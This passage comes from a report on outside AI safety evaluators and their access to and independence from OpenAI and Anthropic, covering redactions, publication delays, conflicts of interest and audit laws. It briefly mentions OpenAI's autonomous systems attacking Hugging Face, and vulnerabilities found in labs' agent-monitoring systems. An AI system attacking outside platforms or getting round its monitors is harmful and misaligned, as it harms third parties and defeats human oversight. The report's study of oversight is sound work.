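| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a conversation | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

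The last row matters because a redaction is less useful for hiding bad news if readers know about it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal, which might look worse than the original remark. But readers who learn only of the refusal still don't know what the employee said.

Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so it could act on a finding about an internal model even if the public never sees that finding.

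OpenAI has selected its largest reinforcement learning run so far for METR to evaluate, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, so it is close to a collaborative evaluator in the strict sense. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Assessing a possible buyer independently is awkward, even for an evaluator with no plans to sell.

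OpenAI's critics complain most about assessors' narrow access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about OpenAI might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

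Delays are easier to justify than most restrictions, because publishing a security weakness before the company has fixed it could help an attacker. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI included time to fix findings among its principles for outside assessors. But a company that can keep extending the delay has something close to a veto over publication, so the deadline matters as much as the company's right to ask for a delay.

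### After a harsh report

So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept working with METR after it published criticism. In March 2026 a METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in October Anthropic announced the much closer arrangement. On 22 October, METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research published a similar report on OpenAI's monitoring. Less than a month later, OpenAI said it had preliminarily agreed to another such test.

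METR has also disagreed with a developer's judgment of its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was METR's fifth published review of an Anthropic risk report in just over a year. The review appeared only in November, so it is too early to know whether it will affect METR's access.

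These cases are evidence against the fear that one critical report ends an evaluator's relationship with a company. They are weaker evidence about how a company would respond to findings that are very expensive for it. A vulnerability report helps a developer repair its defences, but a conclusion that it should stop training a model could cost it billions of dollars. Readers also can't tell from METR's published work whether an evaluator softened a sentence to avoid conflict, or whether a company passed over a harsher organisation when choosing whom to invite.

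The Transluce pilot will provide a small test. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce may be negotiating access for the second assessment while writing up the first, when everyone involved is likely to be thinking about the value of future access, A.

### Access or distance

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work closely with developers. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a company may have used the model internally for months, and some of the worst risks could arise during that period. Apollo cites the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argues that tests of a final version could not have caught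 the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider can't learn about those procedures by sending the model questions.

The published work supports the claim that evaluators learn more when they have access. METR needed inside access to find the weaknesses in the companies' internal monitoring and to examine Anthropic's data on its own research. But Transluce's terms forbid it to publish anything about internal-only models, for which Apollo's argument for access is strongest. Access can therefore give the evaluator and the board committee information that the public doesn't get.

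*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. METR is also small compared with Anthropic, and has authority there only for as long as Anthropic allows it.

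The ties and authority are well established, but their effect on METR's reports is unproven. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is one sign that it can be candid with Anthropic. Nobody has compared how well close and distant evaluators find known problems in the same model. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to worry when a developer chooses its own evaluator, but it didn't test the effect of friendships. METR also refuses payment, which removes one of the conflicts that Duflo and colleagues removed.

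### Audits required by law

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). METR, by contrast, has worked with companies by agreement. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

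A developer that dislikes its 2028 audit will still need another in 2029, so it can't respond by ending outside review. But factories in Gujarat also had to have audits, and their auditors filed false reports. A developer that can choose and pay its auditor can look for a more lenient one the next year. Random assignment and central payment would prevent this, though only a few organisations currently have the expertise to assess the largest developers, which limits how much random assignment could achieve.

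Repeat checks would be harder to do on AI systems than in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, and wants companies to make evidence about risk public instead of asking people to trust opaque judgments. Two competent, honest auditors could disagree about the same model, and an accuracy bonus would require some way to decide which of them was right.
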